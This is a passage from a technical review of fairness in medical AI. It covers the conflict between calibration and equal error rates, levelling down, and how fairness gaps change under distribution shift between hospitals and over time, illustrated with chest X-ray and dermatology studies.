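The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. With groups of equal size, the right-hand side in the example is 0.188 × (0.588 − 0.455) = 0.025. The calibration gap is zero, so the whole total comes from the score gaps among sick and healthy patients. Debiasing can shift the total between gaps, but only a more accurate model can reduce it while the population stays the same. In tests on the COMPAS reoffending data, methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. The gaps can be positive or negative, so they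 can cancel in the total.

Calibration and equal error rates can be partly reconciled. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the scores to be calibrated but only the flags to have equal error rates. They prove that both are possible if the model's inputs are informative enough, and they achieved both on the COMPAS data.

The example fails their test. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the flagged patients in each group must be sick. At group B's prevalence, this requires a TPR at least 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 times the FPR. In group A, no rule has a TPR more than 2.25 times its FPR, so the only way to satisfy both conditions is to flag nobody.

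Suppose better images sorted patients into two risk levels, 0.9 and 0.1, with prevalence unchanged. Both groups could then have calibrated scores, a TPR of 0.73 and an FPR of 0.05. But the software would have to score about one in seven of group A's 0.9-risk patients below the threshold, grouping them with low-risk patients so that the lower score is still correct on average.

### What forcing equality can cost

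In the original example, developers could equalise the TPR by flagging more people in group B or fewer in group A. The model can't distinguish between patients with the same kind of image, so it would have to select at random which of them to flag.

| Rule | Sick patients found, A | Sick patients found, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 300 of 400 | 120 of 280 | 200 | 80 |
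| Equal TPR, more flags in B | 300 | 210 | 200 | 440 |
| Equal TPR, fewer flags in A | 171 | 120 | 114 | 80 |
| Equalized odds | 200 | 140 | 133 | 160 |

Flagging more of group B finds 90 more sick patients but raises 360 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile for a deadly but treatable disease. Flagging fewer of group A misses 129 more sick patients there and helps nobody in group B. The last row shows the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds. Compared with a single threshold, it finds 80 fewer sick patients in total and raises 13 more false alarms.

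*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defines levelling down as closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In its hypothetical lung cancer example, a system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Developers first flag more of the doubtful cases among Black patients. Mittelstadt et al. consider this justified because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. If a gap remains, developers can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients.

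Levelling down is common because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness condition. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of the FairLearn toolkit with three fairness measures, the measured rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged group each time.

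Narrowing the gap in error rates sometimes makes a classifier worse for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities with fairness penalties of different strengths. As the TPR gap between men and women shrank, accuracy fell even for the worse-off group. They argue that large networks fit the training data almost perfectly, so a penalty calculated on those data has no real gap to correct. The penalty can still damage the network, and this can close the gap on test data, because a classifier that guesses at random or gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

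Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found the same pattern in chest X-ray models. Three methods achieved equalized odds between ethnic groups, but only with penalties so strong that AUC dropped markedly and calibration worsened. The methods did not improve overall performance for any group at any penalty strength; when the TPR rose, so did the FPR. A review, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), notes that levelling down may violate the medical duty to do no harm.

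These results don't show that levelling down is inevitable. Debiasing closed the age gap in the heart-enlargement models described at the start and left their overall performance similar, though this could still hide a loss in one group. An audit can detect such a loss if it reports each group's error rates before and after debiasing, not just the gap between them.

### Which conditions the best possible model meets

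Pfohl and colleagues ask what an audit would find if the model were as good as possible, meaning that its score is the true probability of the outcome given the information it receives. They examine two conditions:

- Sufficiency means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group.
- Separation means that sick people have the same spread of scores in every group, and so do healthy people. It implies equalized odds at every threshold.

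Which condition holds depends on how the groups differ. The researchers describe these differences with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In the first three graphs in the table, the inputs cause the outcome. For example, smoking contributes to a later stroke. In the other three, the disease causes the inputs, such as when pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. The table gives the results for the best model that doesn't take the patient's group as an input.

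| Graph | What differs between groups | Sufficiency guaranteed? | Separation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, but not the risk for given inputs | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The risk for given inputs | No | No |
| Complex causal shift | Both of these | No | No |
| Label shift | Prevalence, but not how the disease looks | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks, but not prevalence | No | No |
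| Complex anticausal shift | Both prevalence and how the disease looks | No | No |

If the best model also receives group membership as an input, sufficiency holds in all six cases, but separation isn't guaranteed in any. The example with risks of 0.6 and 0.2 corresponds to covariate shift, because a given image indicates the same risk in both groups.

Label shift produces the opposite pattern. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick and 20% of healthy people in both groups, but prevalence is 50% in group A and 10% in group B. A model that flags every shadow has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups, so it passes an audit of equalized odds. Yet a flagged patient has an 80% chance of being sick in group A and only a 31% chance in group B. A model that also used group membership and flagged only patients with a risk above 0.5 would estimate risk correctly, but its TPR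 in group B would be zero.

Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs identify the group almost perfectly, as chest X-rays nearly do, the best model behaves as though it had been given the group directly. It will therefore be calibrated within each group, and its error rates will generally differ between groups.

### Controlled evaluation

To find out whether a difference in the patient mix explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation. Auditors choose a variable V that might explain it, such as the kind of image. They then weight everyone in the test set so that V has the same distribution as in group a, and compare the results:

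weight ∝ P(group a | V)

Tₐ = performance in group a − weighted performance of the whole test set.

In the first example, the model detects 420 of the 680 sick patients in both groups combined, a TPR of 0.62, compared with 0.43 in group B. After weighting to match group B's mix of images, the combined TPR is also 0.43, so T is zero and the mix of images explains the whole difference. If the model had missed half of group B's suspicious images but none of group A's, group B's TPR would be 0.21 and the weighted TPR would be 0.37. T would then be −15 points, which the mix of images doesn't explain.

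Which variable V to control for depends on the causal graph. If the model has no access to group membership, controlling for the inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the true diagnosis explains it under label shift. Controlling for the model's score tests for sufficiency in any of the graphs.

The researchers checked these predictions on simulated data, training on 50,000 cases and testing on 20,000 in each setting. Controlling for the inputs removed the differences in performance only under covariate shift or when the inputs revealed the group. Controlling for the diagnosis did so only under label shift, and only if the model wasn't given the group. Adding the group to the inputs generally improved predictions wherever it carried extra information, but it often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse. An audit of only one of these rates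 could therefore make an improved model look worse for some group.

They also used census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 (about 950,000 people) and whether people on low incomes had public health insurance (about 730,000). For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. For income, the improvements were smaller and the inputs explained more of the gaps. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the results show how to use the method but can't confirm its explanations.

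A poor model can pass a controlled evaluation. Suppose a disease has an unusual appearance that is common in group B and rare in group A, and the model scores such images far too low because its training data contained few of them. It makes the same mistake in both groups, so controlling for the image gives T = 0, although most of the patients it harms are in group B. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. In the first example, a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.40 and everyone in group B a score of 0.28 would be calibrated within both groups but useless for diagnosis.

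Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate errors due to poor training from those that even the best model would make. Auditors can look for the first kind by checking whether more data or a better model improves the results for the affected group. The analysis also assumes that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal.

### The case for equal sensitivity

In the label-shift example, a sick patient in group B with a clear shadow gets no flag because the disease is rare in her group, though her image is no less suspicious than that of a flagged patient in group A. One could reasonably object that sick people should have the same chance of detection whatever their group. *CheXclusion* cited a similar practical reason, the needs of clinical diagnosis, for choosing equal true positive rates as its fairness measure.

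The harm-based argument for one threshold assumes that an error does equal harm to everyone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harm may justify group-specific thresholds. If patients in group B are less likely to get a second X-ray when their symptoms persist, a missed diagnosis may harm them more. That would justify a lower threshold for group B, though not necessarily one that makes the two TPRs equal.

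A gap may also reveal poor measurement. The risks of 0.6 and 0.2 are correct only given what the images show. Suppose group B's hospital has an older scanner, and a better one would divide its 800 unremarkable cases into 200 patients with a risk of 0.6 and 600 with a risk of about 0.07. The model would then detect 240 of the 280 sick patients, and group B's TPR would rise from 0.43 to 0.86. A calibration audit would not have revealed the problem with the old images. Mittelstadt and colleagues give a real example in which pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities, which delayed treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic. They regard gaps as useful warnings of such problems, but object to selecting models for their small gaps.

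Unequal care can produce a gap in the same way. Jones and Glocker describe a hypothetical case in which inconsistent referral policies mean that patients in different places have ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease. If later stages are easier to see, the TPR will differ by place. The appropriate remedy is earlier referral, since moving the threshold would not fix the delay. Other gaps have causes that are hard to remove. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues suggest that diagnosis may be inherently harder in older patients because they often have several illnesses, and warn that forcing equality in such cases could leave everyone worse off.

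### Naming the measure and the reason

Developers who report several measures still have to choose among them. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, reports gaps in error rates and AUC along with two measures of calibration error, but doesn't claim that a model can satisfy all of them. Neher and Wolfson (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that the choice depends on the clinical use and the type of disparity. They focus on calibration.

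If doctors read the score as a probability and weigh it against the risks of a biopsy, calibration within groups matters most, because a score that is miscalibrated for one group would mislead them about those patients. If the software decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a patient it misses waits longer, which is a strong reason to compare true positive rates. If false alarms lead to invasive tests, the false positive rate matters as well.

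A certificate can also set a minimum TPR for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups, as Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. If the TPR had to be at least 0.70 in every group, the model in the first example would fail, and developers couldn't fix that by missing more patients in group A. They could still pass by flagging everyone, so the certificate would also need to limit false alarms. If the FPR also had to be at most 0.35, no threshold would meet both limits for group B, and the developers would need better images or a better model.

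## Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

Hospitals often use models that developers trained and tested on patients from elsewhere. Distribution shift is any difference between the developers' data and the data the model is used on. It can create a gap between groups even if the original audit had a large sample, correct diagnoses and a suitable measure.

### How two hospitals can differ

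*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by what changes between two sites and what stays the same. The table also includes prevalence shift, which Yang and colleagues measure within each group. The home hospital is the one whose data the developers used.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
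|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | The share of each group | Not specified | The new hospital has more patients over 80 |
| Covariate shift | The mix of images | The risk of disease for a given image and group | More patients have their X-ray in bed, with a portable machine |
| Label shift | How common the disease is overall | How sick and healthy people look in each group | Tuberculosis is more common in the new region |
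| Prevalence shift | How common the disease is within a group | Not specified | Heart enlargement is more common among the new hospital's Black patients |
| Concept shift | The risk of disease for a given image and group | The mix of images | Doctors at the new hospital use stricter criteria for pneumonia |

Pfohl and colleagues used some of these terms for differences between groups at one site. Here they describe differences between sites.

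Prevalence can shift much more in one group than in another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 study, lists how often each group has an enlarged heart. In MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, 17.6% of Black patients and 15.5% of white patients have one. In CheXpert, from Stanford, the figures are 19.6% and 11.5%, so the gap grows from about 2 percentage points to 8.

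A closed gap can reopen under covariate shift. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases on X-rays of standing patients but only 70% on bedside X-rays, which are often less clear. For both kinds of X-ray, 10% of patients have the disease and the false positive rate (FPR) is 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside X-rays, home hospital | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate (TPR), home hospital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
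| Bedside X-rays, new hospital | 25% | 60% |
| TPR, new hospital | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The model handles each kind of X-ray as before. The 7-point gap appears because more of group B's patients have bedside X-rays at the new hospital. If the share of group A's patients with bedside X-rays had also risen to 60%, the TPR would have fallen to 0.78 in both groups.

Pure label shift would not have this effect, because it leaves each group's TPR and FPR unchanged. It changes only the share of flagged patients who are sick.

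Hospitals rarely differ in only one of these ways, and most shifts in practice are compound, according to Barrainkua and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their datasets in overall prevalence, prevalence within groups, and images. Even small differences are significant in samples this large, but some of these were substantial.

### Chest X-ray models away from home

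Yang and colleagues used six public datasets from three countries. The percentages show how common each label is. An effusion is fluid around the lungs, a pneumothorax is air that has escaped around them, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

| Dataset | Location | Images | No Finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
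| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four labels, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods were ordinary training, two that give small or badly served groups more influence, two adversarial ones that remove group information, and one that averages the network's weights during training. For each attribute, they compared two groups, such as patients aged 80–100 with those aged 18–40, or white men with Black women. They measured the gap in miss rates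 for the three diseases and in false positive rates for "No Finding".

On the home data, ordinary models had age gaps of up to 30 points. Debiasing could close large gaps with little loss of overall performance, as in the heart-enlargement example at the start.

The researchers then tested the models on the other five datasets. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, they calculated the correlation between the models' results on the original dataset and their results on the others. The correlation for AUC was high in every combination, so models that were more accurate on the original dataset were generally more accurate on the others too. The correlation for the fairness gap ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive (below 0.5) in three more.

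In the five combinations with a negative correlation, developers who picked the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital would have tended to pick one with a larger gap elsewhere. A strong positive correlation is only partly reassuring, because the models can keep the same ranking while their gaps change in size. If every model's gap grew by 10 points at the new hospital, the correlation would be perfect, but no audit at the original hospital would have predicted the new gaps.

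Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results about a particular hospital. CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race, so the findings on race depend on one other site. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each dataset to maximize the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. That share depends on how common the disease is, so a change in prevalence can move the threshold and change the error rates, even under pure label shift. A hospital that kept the developers' threshold might see different gaps.

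On data from the hospital where they were trained, "No Finding" models with smaller FPR gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration error, the average distance between predicted and observed risk. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. This fits the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict. A new hospital that uses the scores as probabilities could therefore be worse off with the model that looked fairest in an audit of error rates.

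### Splitting a new gap into its parts

Yang and colleagues also give a formula that divides the gap at a new site into the part that existed at home and the part that the shift added. Let R₁ and R₂ be an error rate in two groups, and let c₁ and c₂ be the changes in those rates between the home site and the new one. Then

R₁(new) − R₂(new) = [R₁(home) + c₁] − [R₂(home) + c₂],

which rearranges to

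new gap = home gap + (c₁ − c₂).

In the bedside example, the home gap in TPR is zero, group A's TPR doesn't change, and group B's falls by 0.07. The new gap is 0 + (0 − (−0.07)) = 0.07. Kallus and Zhou's formula for the gap left by selection bias is the same identity with a home gap of zero.

The researchers applied it to an ordinary "No Finding" model that they trained on CheXpert and then tested on MIMIC-CXR. They report a gap between women and men of −0.1 points on CheXpert, which was not significant, and 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR. The share of sick patients whom the model labeled healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

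These figures don't add up exactly. If every gap is women's rate minus men's, the sum is −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, not 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if all four numbers lay at the edge of their rounding ranges. If women's rate at home was instead 0.1 points higher than men's, the sum is exactly 3.2. The study does not state which group's rate it subtracts from the other's, but this is the most likely explanation. With either sign, almost the whole gap comes from the 3.1-point difference between the two changes, which an audit at home could not have detected.

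The formula shows where the change occurred but doesn't explain it. "No Finding" is about four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert, so the best threshold by F1 score was probably lower there, which would raise the FPR for both sexes. A lower threshold alone would not explain why the rate rose so much more for women. In a separate test on their home data, the researchers balanced the test set so that every combination of age and race had the same size and prevalence. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained, so differences in prevalence were only part of the cause.

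Across a wider set of labels and attributes, the shift's unequal effect on the two groups was always a significant part of the fairness gap at the new hospital. To prevent this, developers need to know how the new hospital differs from the old one for each group.

### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

If developers can't rely on a small gap at home to choose among candidate models, they need another method. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only home data. They first excluded models whose overall AUC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they then calculated the difference between the chosen model's gap at the new site and the smallest gap among the candidates there, and averaged this difference over 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute.

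Two rules that picked the model encoding the least demographic information did better on average than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. To measure encoding, the researchers froze the network's internal representation of each image and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it. The worse the classifier did, the less demographic information the representation encoded. Among the training methods, one of the two adversarial ones had the smallest average gap at the new sites.

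A plausible reason is that such models depend less on group membership as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A model may learn from the Boston data that effusions are more common among older patients, and rely more on signs of age than on signs of fluid. Debiasing can balance the resulting errors for Boston's mix of patients, but the balance may not hold where age and effusion are less closely linked. A model that can't recognise age can't use this shortcut, so it doesn't make the errors that would need balancing.

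The evidence for the rule is weaker than its published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce a p-value that small. It apparently comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples for each rule, and drawing more resamples would make it even smaller. The 42 settings also aren't independent, since they share datasets and models, and only eight of them involve race. The result is useful as an average, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will pick the fairest model for a particular hospital.

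There are also reasons to keep some demographic information. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a cause of breast cancer, so a model should rely on it as much as its true effect justifies and no more. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, note that melanoma is more common in lighter skin and keloid scarring in darker skin, and warn that removing such information may make a model less accurate. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model sometimes needs to know a patient's group to estimate risk correctly, so removing group information can also make scores less well calibrated within groups. But relying too heavily on demographic information harms atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

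### Testing whether a gap comes from a shortcut

A model can encode a patient's age without using it, so Brown and colleagues test whether a model's fairness changes when it encodes more or less of such information.

1. The researchers give a disease classifier an additional output that estimates the patient's age from the same internal representation.
2. They vary how this output affects training. Positive settings make the network encode more about age, and negative ones make it encode less. With 25 settings and five random seeds each, this produces 125 models.
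3. For each model, they freeze the representation and train a new output to predict age from it. A larger error means that the model encodes less about age.
4. They measure how strongly each model's TPR and FPR vary with age, and calculate the rank correlation between this disparity and the error from step 3, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

A significant negative correlation is a sign of shortcut learning, because it means that models that encode less about age are fairer. The researchers tried the test on effusion in the NIH X-rays. They also removed some patients from the training data to create one version in which age and effusion were strongly linked and another in which they were almost unrelated. They then tested a model that recognises skin conditions, focusing on acne.

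| Model | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | 11.2 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced data | close to 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (p = 0.075) | No |

The acne model was much less sensitive for older patients and encoded age strongly, but changing the encoding didn't significantly change the disparity. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as a condition that looks different in some patients or labels of uneven quality. But the acne correlation is almost as large as the one that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the test doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

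The experiment also shows that the amount of encoding is a poor guide to disparities when models are trained on different datasets. Some effusion models from each dataset predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. For patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of a flag changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, compared with about 47% in those trained on the data with a stronger link. This is consistent with the selection rule, which compares models trained on the same data. Among models trained on the strongly linked data, less encoding went with smaller disparities.

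In a further test on CheXpert, heart-enlargement models that encoded more about race tended to have larger gaps between Black and white patients. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so removing information about race would have reduced accuracy very little there. For effusion in the strongly linked data, reducing the encoding of age roughly halved the disparity but slightly reduced accuracy. Balancing the training data worked better and barely changed AUC compared with the original data.

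The test shows whether a shortcut exists but not how much harm it does, and it needs enough patients to measure the disparity precisely. It uses only data from the home site. Developers can use it to learn that a gap depends on a link that may differ elsewhere, but they can't use it to predict the gap at a new hospital.

### Testing what changed between two sites

With some labelled cases from the new site, developers can investigate why fairness failed to carry over. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, start from a condition that guarantees it will. A model's equalized odds gap is the same at both sites if its inputs have the same distribution at each site among people with the same group and diagnosis (inputs X are independent of site S given diagnosis Y and group A). The bedside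 example violates this condition because the X-rays of sick patients in group B are different at the new hospital.

Their method tests whether the site directly affects each variable. The researchers draw a graph of which variables cause which, then reweight the two datasets so that a variable's causes have the same distribution in both. If the variable's own distribution still differs, the site affects it directly. For instance, a skin condition may be more common at the new site only because the patients are older. If its frequency still differs after reweighting by age and sex, the remaining difference must have another cause.

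The first application was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. In the US test data, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups, so an auditor could reasonably have called the model fair. In the Colombian data, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

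The tests showed that everything in the graph had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the US. Three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex. The photographs also differed, even among patients of the same sex and similar age who had the same condition. Among older women with one diagnosis, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia, though this comparison included only 61 US cases and 18 Colombian ones. The requirement for equalized odds to carry over was therefore not met.

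The second application shows that a model's fairness can change even from one ward to another. Using records from one Boston hospital, the researchers trained a model to predict whether patients in general intensive care units would stay longer than three days, then applied it to the hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

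The researchers then debiased the model for age by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds. In the general units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points. An audit of the general units alone would have shown that the adjustment worked, even though it made the model less fair in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues explain that debiasing at the home site provably carries over to other sites only in special cases, mostly when nothing but the demographic mix changes.

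A test that finds no effect of the site is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the sample from the new site is small. In the intensive care data, the tests found direct effects on age, sex, other illnesses and treatments, but not on laboratory results or length of stay. The researchers recommend using the method to find potential problems, not to declare a variable safe. The method also depends on the graph being right, and the data did not include the reason for each patient's admission, which probably influenced everything else.

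A debiasing method can also fail to carry over when developers retrain the model for each dataset. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) compared two models that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. One was an ordinary model, and the other weighted patients by race to match a target population and accounted for missing data.

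| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients: largest difference in flag rates between racial groups | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Diabetes patients: lowest group TPR as a share of the highest | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Medicare claims: largest difference in flag rates | 69.3 points | 73.0 points |
| Medicare claims: lowest group TPR as a share of the highest | 0.66 | 0.63 |

On the researchers' main test set, 20,203 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, debiasing reduced the difference in flag rates but made the true positive rates less equal. On insurance claims from the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, neither measure improved. The confidence intervals for the two models overlap in every comparison, so the apparent harm is as uncertain as the benefit. The claims are also synthetic and may not reproduce how groups differ in real hospitals. The researchers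 trained new models on the claims, so they tested whether the debiasing method works on other data, not whether an already trained model stays fair.

### Guarantees when the shift is limited

Developers who have no data from the new hospital can guarantee fairness there only if they assume something about how it differs from the original one. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, prove that finding the most accurate fair model for an unseen site is impossible in general without such assumptions.

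One possible assumption is that developers know which measurements will change. In a simulated example from Singh and colleagues, a model predicts flu from a person's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature, and the sites differ in how well they measure temperature. A model that used all three inputs became less accurate as that difference grew. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but made error rates less equal between adults and children. Leaving out temperature and also enforcing fairness on the home data kept accuracy stable and the gaps small. The rule is to keep only inputs that make the site irrelevant to the diagnosis once their values are known. This rule is hard to apply to X-rays because a machine or a patient's position can affect every pixel. In the intensive care example, it would have left no usable inputs.

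*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the largest gap a finished model could have at any site within stated limits. Developers need to know the model's results for each group at the home site, the type of shift, and a limit on how far each group's data may shift. The guarantee holds whatever caused the shift, but it treats the home results as exact, so developers would also have to allow for sampling error.

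Label shift is the simplest case. Because the TPR and FPR stay the same in each group, the equalized odds gap can't change at all. The share of people flagged does change. If Q is a group's prevalence, its flag rate is

Q × TPR + (1 − Q) × FPR,

so a change of ΔQ in prevalence changes the flag rate by ΔQ × (TPR − FPR). For two groups whose prevalence may move by at most B_A and B_B, the bound is

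new gap in flag rates ≤ home gap + B_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|.

If a model has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 for both groups at both hospitals, and there is no gap between the groups' positive prediction rates at the original hospital, then a change of at most 10 points in each group's prevalence can't produce a gap of more than 15 points at the new one. The gap reaches 15 only if prevalence rises by 10 points in one group and falls by 10 in the other. If prevalence rises equally in both, the gap stays at zero, but the bound is still 15 because it doesn't depend on the direction of the changes.

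The bound is also larger for more accurate models, since their TPR and FPR are further apart. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness guarantees. In medicine, it is partly a reason not to measure fairness by flag rates, because a good model should flag more people in a group with more disease.

For covariate shift, the bound depends on weights ω that compare how common each kind of patient is at the new site and at home. If β is a group's flag rate at home, the shift can add at most

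√(β(1 − β) × variance of ω)

to the gap in flag rates for each group. In the bedside example, ω for group B is 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 for standing patients and 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 for bedside ones, and its variance is 0.65. The group's flag rate at home is 17.5%, so the bound allows a gap of 31 points. The actual gap in flag rates is 0.7 points, because the rate in group B falls only from 17.5% to 16.8%. The bound is this loose because it has to cover the worst possible model, one that flags patients according to the kind of X-ray they had. For a model that flagged every bedside X-ray and no others, the formula would give the exact change, 35 points.

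To bound the TPR gap under covariate shift, an auditor needs an upper and a lower limit for each group's TPR at the new site, and justifying those limits is the difficult part. For example, if group A's TPR lies between 0.80 and 0.88 and group B's between 0.75 and 0.87, the gap is at most 13 points.

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real shifts in about 1.6 million US census records. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups compared were women and men. Between 2014 and 2018, the data within each state changed roughly as under label shift. The bound on the gap in flag rates was larger than the actual change, as an upper bound should be, but of the same order of magnitude. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift. For these differences, the equalized odds bounds also overestimated the gap and were tighter for accurate models,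 while the bounds on flag rates were useful only for some thresholds.

These results are encouraging for data that approximately fit one type of shift. However, Chen and colleagues note that their bounds for covariate and label shift can't simply be added together for a compound shift. The dermatology tests found compound shifts, and the X-ray datasets appear to have them too. A bound for either shift alone would therefore depend on an assumption that the evidence contradicts for a chest X-ray model.

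Setting limits on the shift also requires information about the new hospital. For label shift, an estimate of each group's prevalence there may be enough. For covariate shift, developers would need unlabelled X-rays from each group at that hospital. A hospital with enough of its own confirmed diagnoses can measure the gap directly instead of bounding it, though in the earlier example a tolerance of 5 points required 776 sick patients in the smaller group.

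## How fairness changes after a model is deployed

An audit result can go out of date even if a hospital uses the model only on the kind of patients it was tested on. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, define fairness drift as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", meaning that performance changes over time by different amounts for different groups. This can happen because patients and medical practice change, because someone updates the model, or because staff act on its predictions and so change the recorded outcomes.

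### Changes in patients and practice

A model's performance can change a great deal while the model stays the same. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts whether patients will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients did. In February 2021 the hospital started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure fell to one in 136. Among patients of the original kind, it was still one in 22.

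Often the change is in how common a disease is, and it may affect one group more than another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens if prevalence changes within groups while sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. As under label shift between hospitals, equalized odds survive but flag rates change. The share of flagged patients who are sick changes too. For a group with prevalence Q, it is

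Q × TPR / (Q × TPR + (1 − Q) × FPR).

Suppose groups A and B have the same figures at the audit, and the disease then becomes twice as common in group B.

| | Both groups at the audit | Group B three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| TPR | 85% | 85% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| Patients flagged | 17.5% | 25% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 49% | 68% |

An audit of error rates still finds no gap, but the groups' flag rates now differ by 7.5 points, and the share of flags that are correct differs by 19 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can have equal flag rates both before and after such a change only if the two groups' prevalences change in one exact ratio. In this example, the prevalences would have to change by the same number of points.

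This is a reason to prefer error rates if the hospital expects prevalence to change but the disease to look the same. The disease could look different if patients came in earlier or the hospital bought a new scanner.

### Ten years of predictions about surgery

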